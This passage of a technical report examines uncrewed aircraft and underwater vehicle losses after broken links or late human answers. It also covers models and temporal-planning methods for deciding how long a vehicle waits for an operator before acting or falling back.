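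The investigator named two causes: the interference and the failure to get the new plan to the aircraft. Two common practices contributed. Landing crews switched off the satellite modem early so that the satellite crew could move to other work, and satellite crews left old waypoints in their plans.

The pilot had some reason to believe that the aircraft had the new plan. When he sent it, his display briefly showed "Emergency Mission Transmitting", which a recording confirms. But this message meant only that the ground station was sending. If the aircraft had sent back the plan it was holding, the crew could have found the mistake at any time in the next 20 minutes.

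The accident also shows that more time does not always help. Several crews and a maintenance contractor worked on the problem, and the crew soon understood which plan the aircraft was flying, but they could not correct it without a working connection.

### A helicopter that flew the other way

On 2 August 2010, operators lost contact with a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, about 75 minutes after it took off from Patuxent River in Maryland, according to FlightGlobal (2010). Its program should have brought it back to base, but it flew north-west into the restricted airspace around Washington. The operators regained control after moving to another ground control station. By then the helicopter had flown 23 miles (37 km), according to a Navy captain quoted in The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010), and it landed at a nearby field. A Navy spokesman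 in CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* said the helicopter was about 40 miles from the capital.

The Navy blamed a "software anomaly" that let the helicopter deviate from its programmed procedures. It restricted flights and developed a software fix. The Navy gave this explanation while the investigation was in its final stages, so the final findings may have been more detailed.

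The Register, citing Aviation Week, adds that a command apparently reached the helicopter just as it was about to start its lost-link routine. The helicopter then dropped the routine and continued on its course. This detail comes from one press account and may be wrong. If it is right, a late command can do more harm than no command when it arrives during the switch from waiting to acting. Engineers would miss this fault if they tested only commands that arrive in time or never arrive.

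The helicopter broadcast the code for lost communications, and Navy controllers stayed in touch with the Federal Aviation Administration throughout. But the helicopter was not following its plan, so nobody could use the plan to predict its route.

### A Shadow that flew to Colorado

Another drone made a long flight without a link, and the cause is unknown. On 31 January 2017, a US Army Shadow, a small reconnaissance aircraft, lost its connection with the ground during a training flight at Fort Huachuca in Arizona. A search found nothing, and the Army concluded that the aircraft had probably crashed and broken up in the area, according to Army Times' *Army drone that vanished on Arizona flight found in Colorado*. Nine days later, a hiker found it in a tree near Evergreen, Colorado, with one wing missing.

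The Army lost its link to a Shadow drone soon after the catapult launch. An Army spokeswoman confirmed that the drone flew essentially all of its 630 miles (about 1,000 km) outside the Army's control, according to Stars and Stripes' *Questions hover over Army drone's 630-mile odyssey across western US*. The Army was still investigating and gave no cause. The Shadow may have had no usable plan, failed to follow one, or followed one with the wrong destination.

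The Army's first conclusion was reasonable, since an aircraft that goes silent just after launch has often crashed. But the searchers could not tell from silence alone whether the Shadow was on the ground nearby or flying to another state.

### The wrong diagnosis at Nogales

In 2006, a Predator B crashed near Nogales, Arizona. US Customs and Border Protection used the aircraft to watch the Mexican border at night. The crash was the first uncrewed aircraft accident investigated by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The times below come from the board's *Brief of Accident* (2007).

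| Local time, 25 April 2006 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 03:00 | A new pilot takes over. Some time later, his console freezes. |
| 03:32:57 | He transfers control to the second console, which cuts off fuel to the engine. |
| 03:33:01 | An engine warning appears on a display. |
| 03:35:03 | All data from the aircraft stops. |
| About 03:50 | The aircraft hits the ground. |

The ground station had two almost identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for the camera operator. On the console that controlled the aircraft, one lever worked the fuel valve, and its middle position shut off the fuel. On the other console, the same lever worked the camera's iris, and the middle position locked the iris. The checklist for changing consoles included matching the levers first, but the pilot, who later said he was in a hurry, did not use it.

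The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. The alarm for a failed engine used the same tone as every other alarm, and a technician who heard it thought the satellite link had dropped. The pilot also found it hard to tell whether the second console had frozen. He decided to start the lost-link plan, and the technician switched off the ground transmitter. The pilot expected the aircraft to climb to 15,000 feet and fly a preset route until someone regained contact.

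That plan required a working engine. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), the aircraft began the lost-link route but could only glide. To save its battery, it shut down its satellite link and transponder, so controllers could no longer see its identity or altitude. It then sank too low for direct radio contact and crashed within 100 yards of a house, but nobody was hurt.

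The second console had been working all along. The Safety Board concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had quickly recognised the problem. A US Coast Guard crew had restarted the engine of a very similar aircraft in July 2004, after it shut down during the same kind of switch.

Of these accidents, this is also the closest to a case in which a person's answer came too late. The pilot had phoned his former instructor, who was in a nearby hangar. The instructor came over, looked at the console and said that the controls were in the wrong positions. He tried to regain contact, but the aircraft had already descended out of radio range.

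The Safety Board named the skipped checklist as a probable cause, along with the absence of an instructor from the control room. This pilot had been approved to fly only with an instructor present. The Board listed the unresolved console failures as a factor. A log had recorded 16 of them since December 2005. The crash is therefore mainly a case in which something other than the plan destroyed the vehicle. But starting the plan made things worse, because doing so cut the link the pilot could have used to restart the engine.

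As in the Reaper accident, the crew cut the link deliberately. Planners write lost-link plans for a working aircraft that can no longer receive commands from its operator. Both crews also used their plans when they no longer understood what the aircraft was doing, which can happen because of a much broader set of problems.

The Safety Board found other faults in the Nogales plan that probably made little difference that night. A pilot had set the lost-link altitude to 9,000 feet at the start of the mission, and nobody raised it when the aircraft moved to an area that required a higher one. If an aircraft with a working engine had lost its link there, it would have flown too low, with less chance of regaining contact. The plan also did not provide for a landing if the link never returned, so the aircraft would fly a loop until it ran out of fuel and crashed somewhere along it. The agency and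 its contractor had checked the route for people and buildings only on a website, where some of the satellite images were up to three years old.

The border agency had also changed some of its lost-link routes without telling air traffic control. When the aircraft disappeared, controllers expected it to fly the same course as in earlier link failures.

### Lost under the ice

Investigators of underwater losses often have no wreck to examine. The British UUV Autosub2 was lost on 16 February 2005 under 250 metres of ice in Antarctica, about 15 kilometres from the edge of the Fimbulisen ice shelf, according to *Eliciting Expert Judgement for the Probability of AUV Loss* (Griffiths and Trembanis, 2007). The team knew exactly where it was from its beacon but could not reach it, according to the National Oceanography Centre's *Missing in Action*.

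Strutt (2006), in *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen*, attributes the loss to a technical failure on the vehicle. The inquiry could not determine which one. It judged an abort command and a loss of power equally likely. It also estimated where the fault had come from:

| Likely origin of the fault | Probability |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing or assembly | 52% |
| Maintenance | 25% |
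| Design | 14% |
| Operations | 7% |
| External factors | 1% |

These percentages are expert judgements. Griffiths and Trembanis explain that the inquiry's experts met and agreed on a single set of figures, a method that can lead people to conform to the group.

A loss of power would have disabled Autosub2 whatever its plan, whereas an abort command would suggest that its emergency response was dangerous under ice. Rising to the surface or sinking to the seabed does not help a vehicle under an ice shelf. Griffiths and Trembanis note that in open water of moderate depth, a vehicle can do either in an emergency and report its position from there.

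Autosub 3, a later vehicle, also had an emergency beacon and became stuck, but it survived because people could reach it. The National Oceanography Centre's *Loss and return of Autosub 3* describes how a faulty navigation sensor sent the vehicle in the wrong direction in the Celtic Sea. It hit the seabed and got caught in a discarded fishing net. The team estimated its position from the beacon but ran short of time and left it there. Another ship recovered it a few weeks later, and it returned to service after less than two months of repairs.

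A vehicle can also stop under the ice by design. In April 1996, the Canadian UUV Theseus failed to home in on a beacon near the end of a return trip beneath Arctic ice. Its fault response was to park there, according to Marine Technology Magazine's *AUV Operations* (2016). This keeps the vehicle from going further off course, but people must then find it.

The University of Gothenburg's UUV Ran disappeared in early 2024, when its team returned to the Dotson Ice Shelf in Antarctica to repeat a 2022 survey. It had completed one repeat dive, according to the International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration. In the 2022 survey, Ran travelled more than 1,000 kilometres under the ice shelf over 27 days, according to the university's *A whole new view on glacier melting in Antarctica*.

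Ran was programmed to meet the ship at a set point after a long journey under the ice, but it never arrived. The University of Gothenburg's *Underwater vehicle gone missing under a glacier* describes how the ship broke off its voyage home and the crew searched with acoustic equipment, helicopters and drones. They found nothing, and the project leader, Anna Wåhlin, said that Ran was very likely still deep under the ice shelf. The date of the loss is uncertain. The University of Gothenburg's *Ran* puts it in January, while a page from the International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration gives the first weekend of February.

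It remains unknown why Ran missed its rendezvous. It may have hit the ice, lost power, misjudged its position or aborted its mission. The rendezvous was its main chance to get help, so if it got stuck on the way, it could not tell the ship why it was late. Its successful trips in 2022 show that the basic plan could work there, but not how Ran would handle a serious fault.

Operators may keep trying to contact a vehicle that has already been destroyed. In 2014, the operators of the deep-diving research vehicle Nereus lost contact with it. A timeline from UNOLS, which coordinates the US academic research fleet, records constant attempts to reach it by sound from 13:02. The operators repeatedly sent abort codes and turned the ship to improve reception. At 01:46, almost 13 hours later, someone on the bridge saw debris on the surface, and a boat crew confirmed that it came from Nereus. Since the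 debris had to float up first, the vehicle must have broken up while the operators were still trying to contact it. Until the debris was found, they could not tell whether the vehicle was wrecked or the acoustic connection was bad.

### What the accident record leaves out

Most of these cases involve lost contact, and only Nogales includes a helpful human answer that came too late. Late answers may be more common than this suggests, because they can make a mission fail without causing an accident to investigate. For example, an aircraft that waits too long for permission may miss its target and then fly home undamaged.

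Even less is recorded about vehicles that wait safely. The border agency's Predator B had lost its link several times before the Nogales crash and returned each time, but the accident report mentions those flights only because controllers expected the aircraft to follow the same route again. The Register notes that link losses are routine and that operators almost always regain control soon.

People may disagree about which waits count as failures. A Pentagon tester rated Fire Scout missions as incomplete when they were interrupted in certain ways. According to Breaking Defense (2011), the Navy's Rear Admiral Shannon objected that losing the data link for five minutes in a five-hour mission should not count. Five minutes is less than 2 percent of such a flight, which supports Shannon's view if the helicopter is searching open sea, but the loss matters much more if the target appears during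 that time.

Without the uneventful cases, nobody can calculate how often a plan fails. Suppose operators use a plan to return home 1,000 times and lose 2 aircraft, and use a plan to hold 10 times and lose 1. The accident files then contain twice as many failures of the return plan, although the holding plan is 50 times as dangerous each time it is used:

$$\frac{1/10}{2/1000} = 50$$

Loss rates for whole fleets help a little, but they vary widely. Griffiths and Trembanis report that eight of the first ten Seagliders, an early type of underwater glider, were lost, followed by two of the next twelve. The manufacturer Hydroid believed it had lost none of its roughly 150 vehicles, but one had been missing for ten months before someone recovered it, essentially intact. A count made a few months earlier would have included it as a loss. These figures came from developers and manufacturers, and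 they cover losses of every kind, not just those in which a vehicle was waiting for a person.

A vehicle that has lost its link also cannot send data about what happens next, so if nobody finds it, investigators have only records from before the link was lost. In May 2009, a US Predator lost its return link on a mission in support of the war in Afghanistan and never came back. The investigation found no crash site and could not determine the cause, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009). Investigators could explain the 2017 Reaper crash in much more detail because they had ground recordings, data logs and tracking. Well-explained accidents may therefore differ systematically from unexplained ones.

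Because accidents are scarce, researchers can also study faults that a vehicle survived. For Autosub3, Griffiths and Trembanis listed every recorded fault and incident and planned to ask experts how likely each would be to cause a loss in four settings: coastal water, open water, under sea ice and under an ice shelf. A fault that only ends a dive early in open water can count as a serious warning for a mission under ice. However, Griffiths and Trembanis cite research showing that experts choose probabilities close to 0 or 1 too often, and that greater technical expertise does not reduce the bias in their estimates.

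Operators could apply the same approach to waiting by recording every request for a decision, including those that ended well. They would need to log when the request was made, when it was answered, the deadline for the decision, and what the vehicle did while it waited. They could then see how often a vehicle came within a minute of its deadline, without waiting for a crash.

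## How can a vehicle work out when to stop waiting?

Waiting for a human is worthwhile as long as the answer is likely to improve the outcome more than the delay harms it. After the five-minute time-out in their office software failed, Scerri and colleagues turned this idea into a mathematical model that compares whole transfer-of-control strategies, such as "ask the user, wait five minutes, then decide alone". They designed the model for software assistants, but it also fits vehicles fairly well.

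### What the vehicle has to estimate

The model needs four estimates:

- Decision quality, which is the average value of the decisions that a person or machine makes. If a UAV judges a sighting correctly 95 percent of the time, a correct judgement is worth 10 points and a mistake costs 70, its decision quality is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 70 = 6. A human who never made a mistake would score 10.
- The probability that the human will have answered by any given time.
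- The wait cost at each moment.
- The price of buying time, for example by postponing a meeting, and how much time it buys.

Scerri and colleagues write strategies in a notation where *H* stands for the human, *A* for the software agent and *D* for an action that gains time. H(5)A gives the human up to five minutes to answer before the agent decides. *H* alone means asking and waiting without limit, and *A* alone means acting without asking. In H(5)DH(5)A, the agent asks, gains time if it gets no answer in five minutes, gives the human another five minutes, and then decides.

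For the strategy "ask, then act at time *T*", the expected value is

$$EU(T) = \int_0^T f(t)\,[Q_H(t) - C(t)]\,dt + S(T)\,[Q_A(T) - C(T)]$$

Here *Q<sub>H</sub>* and *Q<sub>A</sub>* are the decision qualities of the human and the vehicle, and *C(t)* is the wait cost. The function *f(t)* describes how likely an answer is at each moment, and *S(T)* is the chance that none has come by time *T*. The integral covers the cases in which the human answers in time. For each possible answer time, it subtracts the wait cost from the human's decision quality and weights the result by its probability. The last term covers the cases in which the vehicle decides by itself at time *T*, and it includes the cost of the whole wait.

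### The stopping rule

The best time-out is the *T* with the highest expected value. It can be found by looking at one more moment of waiting. If an answer comes in that moment, the vehicle gains the difference between the human's decision and its own. Whether or not an answer comes, it pays a little more wait cost. It should therefore keep waiting while

$$h(t)\,(Q_H - Q_A) > C'(t)$$

where *h(t)* is the chance per minute of an answer now, given that none has come yet, and *C′(t)* is the rate at which the wait cost is rising. Differentiating the expected-value formula, the method that Scerri and colleagues suggest, gives the same rule if the two decision qualities stay constant.

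Suppose the human's decision is worth 10 points and the vehicle's is worth 6. The wait cost after *t* minutes is 0.05*t*², so it reaches 5 points after 10 minutes and 20 points after 20. Answer times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of *m* minutes, which makes the chance of an answer 1/*m* per minute, however long the vehicle has waited. It should stop when

$$\frac{10-6}{m} = 0.1\,T, \quad\text{so}\quad T = \frac{40}{m}$$

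With a mean answer time of 4 minutes, the best time-out is 10 minutes. If the operator gets busier and the mean grows to 16 minutes, it falls to 2.5 minutes. The expected value of each plan is:

| Plan | Mean answer time 4 minutes | Mean answer time 16 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Ask, act after 2.5 minutes | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| Ask, act after 10 minutes | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| Ask, wait without limit | 8.4 | −15.6 |

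With the faster operator, a 10-minute time-out is hardly better than none, because 92 percent of answers arrive before it expires. A time-out mainly protects against a slow operator, but a vehicle that keeps the 10-minute time-out when its operator slows down does worse than one that never asks.

Even the new best time-out gains only 0.3 points over acting at once, since just 14 percent of answers arrive within 2.5 minutes. If interrupting the operator loses more than 0.3 points, for example because another UAV then waits longer, the vehicle shouldn't ask.

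The best time-out is shorter for a slower operator because each minute of waiting is less likely to bring an answer, while the loss from waiting that minute stays the same. This can reverse if the link may be broken, because silence from a slow operator is weaker evidence of a broken link. With the broken-link figures used earlier (5 percent of requests, 60 minutes on average to recover), the best time-outs for normal answer times of 1, 4 and 16 minutes are about 5, 8 and 2.5 minutes.

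If the wait cost rises by the same amount every minute and the chance of an answer never changes, both sides of the rule stay constant, so the vehicle should either act at once or wait without limit. Scerri and colleagues reach the same conclusion for cases where the human already has control. A time-out makes sense when the wait cost rises faster over time or the chance of an answer falls.

### Where the next moment is a poor guide

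The rule accounts for only the next moment, so it can make a vehicle give up too soon. Suppose the operator who listens to the UUV every hour on the hour always answers immediately. At 9:55, the chance of an answer in the next moment is zero, so under the rule, the UUV would stop waiting. But waiting the full five minutes would be worth 10 − 0.05 × 5² = 8.75 points, compared with 6 for acting now. At 9:50, the ten-minute wait would be worth only 5 points, so the UUV should act. The expected-value formula gives the right answer in both cases because it includes the whole wait.

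A sharp deadline causes the opposite problem. The UAV that met an unexpected radar had 8 minutes before a detour would break its fuel rules. The penalty for waiting may hardly rise until minute 8 and then jump, so a vehicle that checks only the next moment will keep waiting until it is too late. Its software has to account for the jump in advance, so that the vehicle stops waiting early enough to start its fallback action.

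Scerri and colleagues assume that the wait cost stops growing at the deadline, because all the damage has been done by then. This is reasonable for a missed meeting. For a vehicle, the human's answer also loses its value at the deadline. The model can include this by letting *Q<sub>H</sub>* fall over time, but the simple example above does not.

### Buying time

Vehicles can gain time by their own actions. A UAV can back away from a radar, a multirotor can land, and some UUVs can rest on the seabed. In the model, such an action adds a fixed penalty and moves the wait cost back to an earlier point on its curve.

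Suppose the vehicle in the example has waited 10 minutes and can give up points to reset the wait cost to its starting level. If answers take 4 minutes on average, the reset is worth up to 2.5 points. If they take 16 minutes, it is worth only 0.3, because an answer will probably not come in the extra time either. If they take 30 seconds, it is worth about 0.5, because the answer will probably come soon anyway. Scerri and colleagues also found, with a different cost curve, that extra time helped most when the chance of a response was neither very low nor very high.

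This accounting can overestimate how long a UAV can hold. Backing away from a radar doesn't restore fuel, so the estimate will be too high if a planner treats the move as a complete reset.

The model also sets no general limit on how many times to buy time, because any number can be best in some situation. In practice, each further delay usually does more harm than the last, and the office software could not postpone the same meeting more than three times.

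Scerri and colleagues tested strategies on randomly generated groups of 3 to 25 decision makers with different response times and decision quality. In about 70 percent of cases, the best strategy included more than one transfer of control. When the harm from waiting grew very slowly, it was usually best to give the decision to the best decision maker and leave it there. When the harm grew quickly, it was usually best to give that decision maker a brief chance and then act. Longer sequences of transfers were most useful when the harm grew at a rate between these extremes.

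### How the model worked in the office

People's response times change as they move around. Scerri and colleagues estimated that users took 5 minutes on average to reply to a message on their office computer but an hour on a handheld device, so the software needed a different strategy for each situation.

It found these strategies with a Markov decision process, a standard planning method. The planner lists the states the system can be in, the actions available in each, the probability of each outcome and the rewards. An algorithm then finds the best action for every state, taking later steps into account. Each meeting had 2,800 states, mostly because the planner divided time very finely.

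For a small meeting in which a user in the office would take an active part, acting at once had an expected value of 14.8, asking before acting had 41.9, and asking and waiting without limit had −277. For a large meeting that an absent user would only sit in on, acting at once and asking before acting both scored 14.6, and adding a delay to the meeting cut the score to 7.7.

About ten people used the system from June to December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. The earlier failures did not recur, and the remaining mistakes were typically small, such as asking the user a few minutes too early. These results are encouraging, but the researchers were testing the system on themselves and did not run the old and new versions side by side. A week of meetings also gives the software far more chances to learn how fast someone replies than a single UAV flight does.

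### Deadlines in seconds, and answers that may be wrong

The office software assumed that a user's answer was correct, but an operator who has just looked up from another screen may know less about the local situation than the vehicle does. *RIAACT* (Schurr, Marecki and Tambe, 2008) describes a planner that also considers whether to take time to resolve a disagreement between operator and vehicle.

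RIAACT starts with a decision that either the human or the software agents control. The side in control can make the decision or hand it over. If the other side disagrees with the decision made, the team can carry it out anyway or try to resolve the disagreement first. Each step takes an uncertain amount of time, and the team earns a reward only if it finishes before the deadline.

RIAACT also treats time as continuous. For each action in each state, it calculates a curve showing the action's expected value against the time left. The vehicle chooses the action whose curve is highest for the time left. Earlier planners divided time into steps. A planner with long steps can miss the moment when it should switch from waiting to acting, but shortening the steps adds states and eventually makes the calculation too slow.

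In one example, a human takes 3 seconds on average to decide, and the agents take half a second but usually decide less well. If the human has control, the best plan is to let them try while more than 3.6 seconds remain, then hand the decision to the agents. Settling a disagreement takes 9 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 5. When the human disputes the agents' decision, discussion is worthwhile only if at least 14.8 seconds remain. With 14.8 seconds left, the discussion has about an 88 percent chance of finishing in time. A planner that used only the 9-second average would start many discussions that ended too late.

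These exact times may be wrong because one of the reward figures is probably a misprint. Schurr and colleagues list a higher reward for a human decision that the agents dispute than for one they accept, but they also state that resolving a dispute increases the reward.

Schurr and colleagues tested the RIAACT planner in DEFACTO, a disaster-response simulation in which an incident commander and six fire engines try to keep fires from spreading between buildings. A simulated commander had already made a decision that the agents considered harmful, and 8.7 seconds remained before the fires became uncontrollable. The agents' objection was useful half the time. They compared RIAACT with two fixed rules, always accepting the human's decision and always rejecting it, and averaged the number of buildings saved over 50 runs for each setting.

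RIAACT saved more buildings than either rule, but its advantage shrank as discussions got longer, as expected. A discussion that averages 3 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1, almost always ends within 8.7 seconds. One that averages 12 seconds, with a standard deviation of 2, ends by then only about 5 percent of the time. RIAACT's advantage was smallest with the 12-second discussions but still statistically significant (p = 0.016). The experiment supports planning for disagreement, but its simulated commander followed the assumed response times exactly, which a real commander would not do.

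A 2009 version of RIAACT added actions that the team can interrupt at any moment. This lets the team discuss a decision until the last safe moment and then carry out the one it has. Without interruption, the team would have to finish any discussion it started, and if the discussion overran, it would get no reward even though it had a usable decision at the start. A UAV could do the same when it asks an operator to reconsider a route, provided it keeps the original route ready to fly.

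### Many UAVs and a few people

A decision about coordination may not be any single vehicle's responsibility. For example, two groups of UAVs might plan to search the same bend in a river. A human could decide which group goes elsewhere, but each UAV sees only part of the problem. Scerri, Sycara and Tambe (2004), in *Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination*, applied transfer-of-control strategies to this kind of decision in a simulation of many UAVs and a few humans.

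Their system represents each coordination task as a separate role, so the software can identify tasks where human input might help. For each of these tasks, a small program carries the decision through the group. It follows a sequence planned in advance, either getting an answer from a human or making the decision itself, so that a slow human does not hold up the team. The program needs a working network, so a UUV out of acoustic range could not use it. The results were described as initial, and they are better evidence that the design can run than that it would cope with a real fleet.

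The 2002 model has a related weakness, which Scerri and colleagues acknowledge. It plans for one decision at a time, but a person who is handed many decisions is less likely to answer any of them quickly. If ten UAVs each calculate that asking is worthwhile with a 4-minute answer time, their combined requests may raise that time to 16 minutes, which would make asking the wrong choice for most of them.

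### Asking early and working on

The software agents in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (October 2026) each lack a piece of information, such as the longest delivery time a buyer will accept. In each period an agent can search old records, ask the person they all share, or do work that doesn't depend on the answer. It can search or work while it waits for a reply, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first.

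Searching becomes less promising each time it fails. If the chance that the records contain the answer is *p*, and each search finds it with probability *α* when it is there, the chance that the next search succeeds after *k* failures is

$$q(k) = \frac{p\,\alpha\,(1-\alpha)^k}{1-p+p\,(1-\alpha)^k}$$

The same formula could describe a UAV that takes more photographs of a shape in the water. If there is a 60 percent chance that photographs can settle what the shape is, and each one would then do so half the time, the first has a 30 percent chance of success. That chance falls to 21 percent after one failure, 14 percent after two and 8 percent after three. At some point the UAV should stop taking photographs and ask a human.

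An agent with other work to do can benefit from asking earlier, because the answer may arrive while it works. Suppose a UUV has 20 minutes of surveying left and the operator takes 16 minutes on average to answer. If it asks before this work instead of after it, its average wait once the survey ends falls from 16 minutes to under 5. This works only if its modem can reach the operator during the survey.

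The paper also proves that no ranking that scores each agent separately is always optimal, because the value of one question depends on the others in the queue. Solving the whole problem exactly takes too long for large groups. The proposed method instead calculates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other by sharing the human, and uses these delays to choose what to do next. In 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks, its average cost was within 0.07 percent of the optimum, and 18 to 31 percent lower than under three common rules for when to ask. It also had the lowest average cost in a trial where AI agents carried out purchasing tasks.

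Vehicles differ from these agents in ways that limit how far the results apply. A paused software agent only loses time, while a waiting vehicle can also run out of fuel. The penalty for delay rises steadily in the model, and there is no deadline after which an answer is useless. An agent also cannot finish without the missing information, so the model has no equivalent of *A*, the vehicle acting on its own judgement. One central controller coordinates everything, which would rarely be possible for a group of submerged UUVs. The model also assumes that the human always answers correctly and that the controller knows all the probabilities.

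Withdrawing questions should still help vehicles. If a UAV takes a clearer photograph that shows a log, withdrawing its question moves every UAV behind it up the queue.

### When the estimates are wrong

A vehicle that follows the stopping rule is only as good as its estimates. In the worked example, with wait cost *ct*², the general formula for the best time-out is

$$T = \frac{Q_H - Q_A}{2\,c\,m}$$

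Errors in the different estimates therefore multiply. Suppose the true mean answer time is 4 minutes but the vehicle estimates 8. It also estimates that the human's decision is 2 points better than its own instead of 4, and that the penalty for waiting rises twice as fast as it really does. Each error halves the time-out, which falls from 10 minutes to 75 seconds. The expected value drops only from 8.5 to 7.0, but the vehicle now decides without the human in 73 percent of cases instead of 8 percent.

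Decision quality is probably the hardest of these to estimate, because it can depend on rare mistakes. The UAV at the start of this section scored 6 because it was wrong 5 percent of the time. If its true error rate is 10 percent, its score is 2 and the best time-out is 20 minutes. Telling these error rates apart takes many test cases, and the sightings on a real mission may be harder than those in the test.

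Answer times are easier to record, but averaging only the answers received underestimates the true mean. Suppose the true mean is 16 minutes and the vehicle always gives up after 2.5 minutes. The answers it receives take only 1.2 minutes on average, because it never sees the slow ones. A vehicle that used this average would raise its time-out to 33 minutes, which has an expected value of −6.1. For exponential answer times, the correct estimate of the mean is the total time spent waiting, including on requests the vehicle abandoned, divided by the number of answers. Counting link failures as slow operators causes the opposite error and can make the vehicle give up too early when the link is fine.

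If the operator's speed is uncertain, the vehicle can choose a compromise time-out. Suppose mean response times of 4 and 16 minutes are equally likely. The best time-out is then about 4.7 minutes, which is worth 8.2 points with the fast operator and 6.1 with the slow one. Even with the slow operator, waiting this long is slightly better than acting at once. The ground station could reduce the uncertainty by reporting how many requests are in the queue.

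Scerri and colleagues tested how sensitive their office software was to such errors by changing one setting at a time and counting how often the resulting plan had the software ask, delay or decide. Near the values they used, small changes made little difference. Elsewhere, the plan could change abruptly. For example, as the mean response time grew, the software switched fairly suddenly from asking often to deciding almost everything itself. Near such a switch, a small error could make a vehicle behave very differently. The test did not measure how much harm a wrong setting would cause.

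Users could also limit the software's actions regardless of the estimates, for example by forbidding it to decide alone in the last five minutes before a meeting. The planner then worked backwards from that limit to avoid any state that left no permitted action, and every action that might lead to such a state. If the UAV near the radar may not choose the detour alone, it can still fly home, which is possible with a full reserve until minute 25. If its owner also forbade it to turn back without permission, the planner would show before launch that the UAV had no permitted action if the operator did not reply.

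## How can a plan be built to survive a late answer?

When the stopping rule shows that waiting is no longer worthwhile, the vehicle needs a safe next step. Planners can check for one before launch by listing every time limit in the mission and marking the durations they don't control, such as the operator's answer time. They then test whether the vehicle could meet all the limits whatever those durations turn out to be.

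### Putting the wait into the plan

A common tool for building such a plan is a temporal network, a set of events with limits on the time between them. In the simplest kind, the planner chooses when every event happens. A "simple temporal network with uncertainty" also includes durations that the planner can't control but that fall between a known minimum and maximum.

Suppose a UUV rests on the seabed under a shipping lane and asks the crew of its support ship for permission to surface. The crew approve the request 5 to 30 minutes later. They then need 10 minutes to stop the traffic, which they can hold only briefly, so the UUV must start its climb between 10 and 18 minutes after the approval.

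If the approval reached the UUV instantly, the vehicle could wait for it, wait 10 more minutes, and then climb. Such a plan is dynamically controllable, which means the vehicle can always complete it by basing each decision only on what it has observed so far.

Strong controllability is a stricter test, which *Dynamic Controllability of Temporal Plans in Uncertain and Partially Observable Environments* defines as having a single schedule that works whatever the durations turn out to be. The UUV's plan fails this test because the UUV must start its climb by minute 23 if the crew approve after 5 minutes, but no earlier than minute 40 if they approve after 30. If the crew always took 5 to 10 minutes to approve, starting the climb between minutes 20 and 23 would work in every case, and the UUV could surface without receiving the message.

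The network can also supply a time-out. *Uncertainty in Soft Temporal Constraint Problems* (2011) describes a rule under which one event must wait until another event occurs or a calculated time is reached. Suppose the UUV may run its navigation sensors for at most 10 minutes before an answer arrives, and the answer takes at most 30 minutes. The UUV should then switch the sensors on when the answer arrives or after 20 minutes, whichever is earlier. This time-out is calculated from the two limits, so it is only as reliable as the 30-minute estimate.

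### The same plan with a 5-minute and a 20-minute delay

Dynamic controllability assumes that the vehicle observes each event as it happens. But an underwater vehicle may receive the crew's approval minutes after they give it. Bhargava, Muise and colleagues accounted for this delay in *Delay Controllability* (2018). Their test is the same as dynamic controllability when there is no delay, and the same as strong controllability when the vehicle never observes the event.

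The plan works if the approval always takes 5 minutes to arrive, as long as the UUV starts its climb 5 to 13 minutes after receiving it. If the approval always takes 20 minutes, the plan fails because the message arrives 2 minutes after the last safe moment to start. The UUV can't climb early instead, because it has no way to detect whether the crew have approved until the message arrives.

Real delays vary, and this causes a less obvious problem. Bhargava, Muise and Williams, in *Variable-Delay Controllability*, consider a vehicle that knows only the shortest and longest possible delay, *d*<sub>min</sub> and *d*<sub>max</sub>. If it must act between *u* and *v* minutes after an event, the time it can safely act, counted from when it receives the message, shrinks in the worst case to

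$$[\,u-d_{\min},\; v-d_{\max}\,]$$

| Delay of the approval | Safe start, counted from its arrival | Does the plan work? |
|---|---|---|
| Always 5 minutes | After 5 to 13 minutes | Yes |
| Always 15 minutes | Within 3 minutes | Yes |
| Always 20 minutes | None | No |
| Anywhere from 5 to 15 minutes | At least 5 minutes, but at most 3 | No |

In the last row, the approval may be 5 minutes old when it arrives, so the UUV has to wait another 5 minutes for the traffic to stop. But it may also be 15 minutes old, which leaves the UUV only 3 minutes to start. The plan works with a constant 15-minute delay but not with one that varies between 5 and 15 minutes.

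Adding the time of the approval to the message would solve this and take only a few extra bytes. If the UUV has an accurate clock, it can then work out exactly when to climb, and the plan works for any delay up to 18 minutes. The crew could also hold the traffic for longer, since the window must be at least as wide as the variation in the delay.

Bhargava, Muise and Williams tested how often simpler checks miss such problems. They generated 1,000 random networks, each with ten durations outside the planner's control, and 733 of the plans were not controllable under variable delays. A check that assumed the shortest delay, zero, wrongly passed 289 of these, or 39 percent. Assuming the average delay wrongly passed 33, and assuming the longest wrongly passed 21. The simpler checks never rejected a plan that worked, so their only errors were the dangerous kind, passing plans that could fail.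 The rates may differ for real missions, which tend to be less random.

The full check is fast enough for fairly large plans. Its worst-case running time grows with the cube of the number of events, so doubling the events multiplies that time by about eight.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The check relies on the planner's limits for how long an answer can take. If the crew might take 50 minutes and the planner entered 30, the guarantee doesn't cover the late answers the UUV needs it for. If a broken link might never recover, the longest delay is infinite, and the plan has to work without the answer.

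The surfacing example also assumes that the crew always say yes. *The Dynamic Controllability of Conditional STNs with Uncertainty* (Hunsberger, Posenato and Combi, 2012) combines uncertain durations with branches that depend on what the system observes. A planner could use this kind of network to require a workable route after "yes" and another after "no". Business and medical processes motivated the work, which offers rules for building a checker but does not provide a finished one.

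Planning for the longest possible delay can also make a plan too cautious. Bhargava, Muise and colleagues, in *Managing Communication Costs under Temporal Uncertainty*, suggest aiming for a probability of success instead, such as 98 percent. The planner must then consider all the messages together. If a plan depends on five messages, each with a 95 percent chance of arriving in time, and the delays are independent, the chance that all five arrive in time is about 77 percent.

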